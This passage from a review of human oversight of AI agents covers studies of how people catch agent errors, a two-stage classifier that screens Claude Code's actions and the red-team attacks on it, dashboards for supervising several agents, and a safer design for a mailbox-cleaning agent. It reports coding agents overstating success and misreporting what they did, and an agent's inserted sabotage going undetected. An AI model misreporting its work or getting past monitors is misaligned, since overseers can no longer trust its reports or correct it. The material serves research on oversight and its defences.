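| Wrong answers that people caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers that people accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People using the new display caught no more errors than before, and they were more confident when they missed one. The study had so few participants that the time saving could be chance and the effect on confidence is uncertain. Some participants redid the task themselves in the browser, which people would have less patience for in everyday use, and this may have hidden a difference between the displays.

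Part of the problem may be that the researchers based the checklist's ticks on the agent's own record. If the record wrongly stated that the agent had met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick.

An accurate display can also mislead people. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied checks did not cover, so the screen showed that the checks had passed. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality, but participants fixed only 28 of the 71 faults. For 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

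In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more to check the code than run the supplied checks, but often their extra checks could not have revealed the fault. In a billing task, for instance, the agent's code ignored refunds. Testing a charge with an equal refund would expose this, but rerunning the supplied example might not. Careful checking also took time. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they recognised the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

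Participants readily identified the faulty code when the checks failed visibly, but they did not stay more careful for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a visible failure, and only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure is based on only six people. Participants fixed about 39 percent of hidden faults before they had seen a visible failure and 40 percent afterwards. The tasks were short, the faults were planted, and one participant admitted making less effort because the stakes felt low.

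Explicit warnings may work better than general displays. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi et al., 2026) cites a study of more than 100 developers, in which 94 percent failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. When a monitor displayed a warning, 56 percent still accepted the malicious code. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the warning prevented many mistakes.

Watching an agent can also distract people from the web pages it is using. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised a web agent with its written plan on one side of the screen and its live browser on the other. Dividing their attention between the two was tiring, and they became less aware of manipulative designs on the pages.

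### Automated approval

If people miss errors even with a good display, a developer can have a second model screen the agent's actions, as in Claude Code's auto mode. The agent can read files, and edit those within the project, without a check. A fast filter examines most other actions and errs toward blocking them. If it flags an action, the screening model reasons about it at more length and makes the final decision.

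Anthropic published error rates for an early version, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked an ordinary action (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Allowed an action that went beyond what the user wanted (52 real actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Allowed an attempt to send data out (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes almost all the needless blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17 percent is only about 9 of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had authorised. For instance, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

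Later, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tried to get artificial attacks past the classifier. Anthropic reports that the share of attacks missed fell from 12 to 7 percent after the classifier was strengthened. Because the attacks were designed to defeat the classifier, these figures don't show how often it fails in normal use. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when the work involves high-stakes changes to live systems.

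With auto mode, the user no longer sees most commands before they run. In the published tests, the classifier had less information than an attentive user could have had. It received the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the commands' output. Leaving out the explanations prevents a persuasive but mistaken one from influencing the decision, and leaving out the output protects the classifier from instructions hidden in a web page. But in the online shop, the count of 12,000 matching accounts would have been in the output, so it would not have reached the user or the classifier.

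Anthropic has since filled one such gap by giving the classifier a project's current status from the version-control software before a command that could discard unsaved changes.

### One person supervising many agents

A person who no longer has to approve each action can run several agents at once. Long and colleagues built a dashboard called ParallelPilot that shows which agents are working and which need an answer. Sixteen developers used it for 20 minutes on one project and used their usual kind of tools on another. With the dashboard, they completed 63 percent more tasks per minute and had an average of 3.3 agents running at the busiest point, compared with 2.3 without it. But they did not feel significantly more in control, or more successful at redirecting the agents.

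The study did not require anyone to review the agents' code, which is where a supervisor would find most errors. If each agent finishes one task an hour and a proper review takes 15 minutes, one person can review the work of four agents, with no time for anything else. With a fifth agent, reviews back up or some work goes unchecked. A dashboard may help the person notice the backlog, but it doesn't shorten the reviews.

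Prompts compete for the user's time, and *Oversight Has a Capacity* points out that each routine request uses up attention the user may need for a dangerous one.

### Reports that agents write about themselves

A supervisor with little time will probably rely on each agent's final message. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that these messages mentioned about one action in eleven. Some omissions are reasonable, since a message listing every file the agent read would be useless. But the proportion was about the same whether or not someone later had to correct the work, so a reader couldn't use the level of detail to decide which sessions to check. The more an agent's work departed from its plan, the more its final message tended to resemble the plan instead of the work.

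Agents also overstate what they have achieved. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 235 false or misleading claims, 69.3 percent of those it examined, as overstated success. In one case, an agent raised the default number of search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see all the serious findings. The agent had inferred this result without checking it, and the new default had no effect because the page was still requesting 100 results at a time.

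Of the user complaints that *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) collected, 10.3 percent involved an agent misreporting what it had done, and 3.2 percent involved an agent misreporting the state of the system it was working on. People only complain about errors they notice, so these figures don't measure how often agents' reports are wrong. The problem can get worse when agents delegate to each other. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass other agents' claims on to the user without verifying them.

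Showing more of the agent's text is unlikely to solve this. Several software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) skipped the reasoning that agents displayed because there was too much of it. Having another model check the agent's report isn't a complete solution either. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared a language model's verdicts on 99 claims with a person's. The model accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the person judged unsupported by the record, so the researchers drew no conclusions about how often the agents' reports were false.

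### Signals taken from the affected system

Users of a web agent in *ReUseIt* (2025) wanted to see confirmation of what the agent said it had done. Such confirmation could have helped a participant ordering pizza in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to the cart, but the cart in the browser contained only two.

The log differed from the cart because the log was the agent's own report. Such a report depends on the model reading the output correctly, remembering it and describing it accurately, and the model can also fill a gap with what it planned to do. The restaurant's website counts the items in the cart regardless of what the agent planned.

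A count of deleted files is harder to get wrong than the agent's statement "I removed the test files". Ordinary software can produce the count by comparing the files on the disk before and after the agent runs, without relying on the agent's account. An interface should display that count directly, because the agent could omit or change it in a summary.

Direct signals can still fail. The count has to cover the right place. In the Windows junctions case, counting only the files in the test folder would have missed the ones that disappeared elsewhere. The agent must also be unable to alter the count. Even an accurate count doesn't show whether the right files were deleted, so it works best beside an expected number or a list that a person can judge.

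### An agent that cleans up a mailbox

Suppose someone asks an agent to clear old newsletters out of a mailbox. In the design below, the agent takes all reversible steps without waiting for approval, and asks for approval once, before it deletes anything permanently.

| Step | Cue the user sees | Source of the cue | Approval needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | "Move newsletters more than a year old to a folder called To Delete" | The agent | No, but the user can edit the plan |
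| Preview | 3,412 messages from 46 senders, with the number from each | A search on the mail server | No |
| Move | "1,200 of 3,412 moved", with a stop button | The number of messages in the folder | No |
| Record | A list of the moved messages, with a button to put them back | The mail server's log | No |
| Permanent deletion, 30 days later | "Permanently delete 3,398 messages from 45 senders? You took 14 back." | The folder and the mail server's log | Yes |

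Only the plan is in the agent's own words. The preview lets the user check the plan by listing 46 senders, which many people could glance down, because few would look through 3,412 messages. In this example, one sender is the user's bank, which sends its statements through a newsletter service. If the user misses it in the preview, they have another 30 days to notice that the statements are gone and restore them.

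The limits should hold even if the agent fails to follow its instructions. The mail server would let the agent move only the messages in the preview, so a mistake later in the task could not affect the rest of the mailbox. The agent's login would not allow it to delete messages permanently, send email or open links. These restrictions would also limit what hidden instructions in a newsletter could make the agent do. Once the user approved the deletion, ordinary software would carry it out instead of the agent.

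The design uses a separate folder instead of the trash because many mail services empty the trash automatically, which would make the move irreversible without anyone approving it. A status display would show "moving" or "finished", and a single soft sound could mark the end of the move. A sound for each message would be a nuisance, because the user asked for thousands of them to be moved.

People may still approve the final prompt out of the same habits that lead them to approve dangerous commands. A user who has forgotten the task may click "yes" without looking at the senders. The prompt should therefore use the mail server's records to name the senders whose messages the user has opened most often, since those are the most likely to have been included by mistake. If the user doesn't answer, the messages stay in the folder, where they take up some storage but do no harm.
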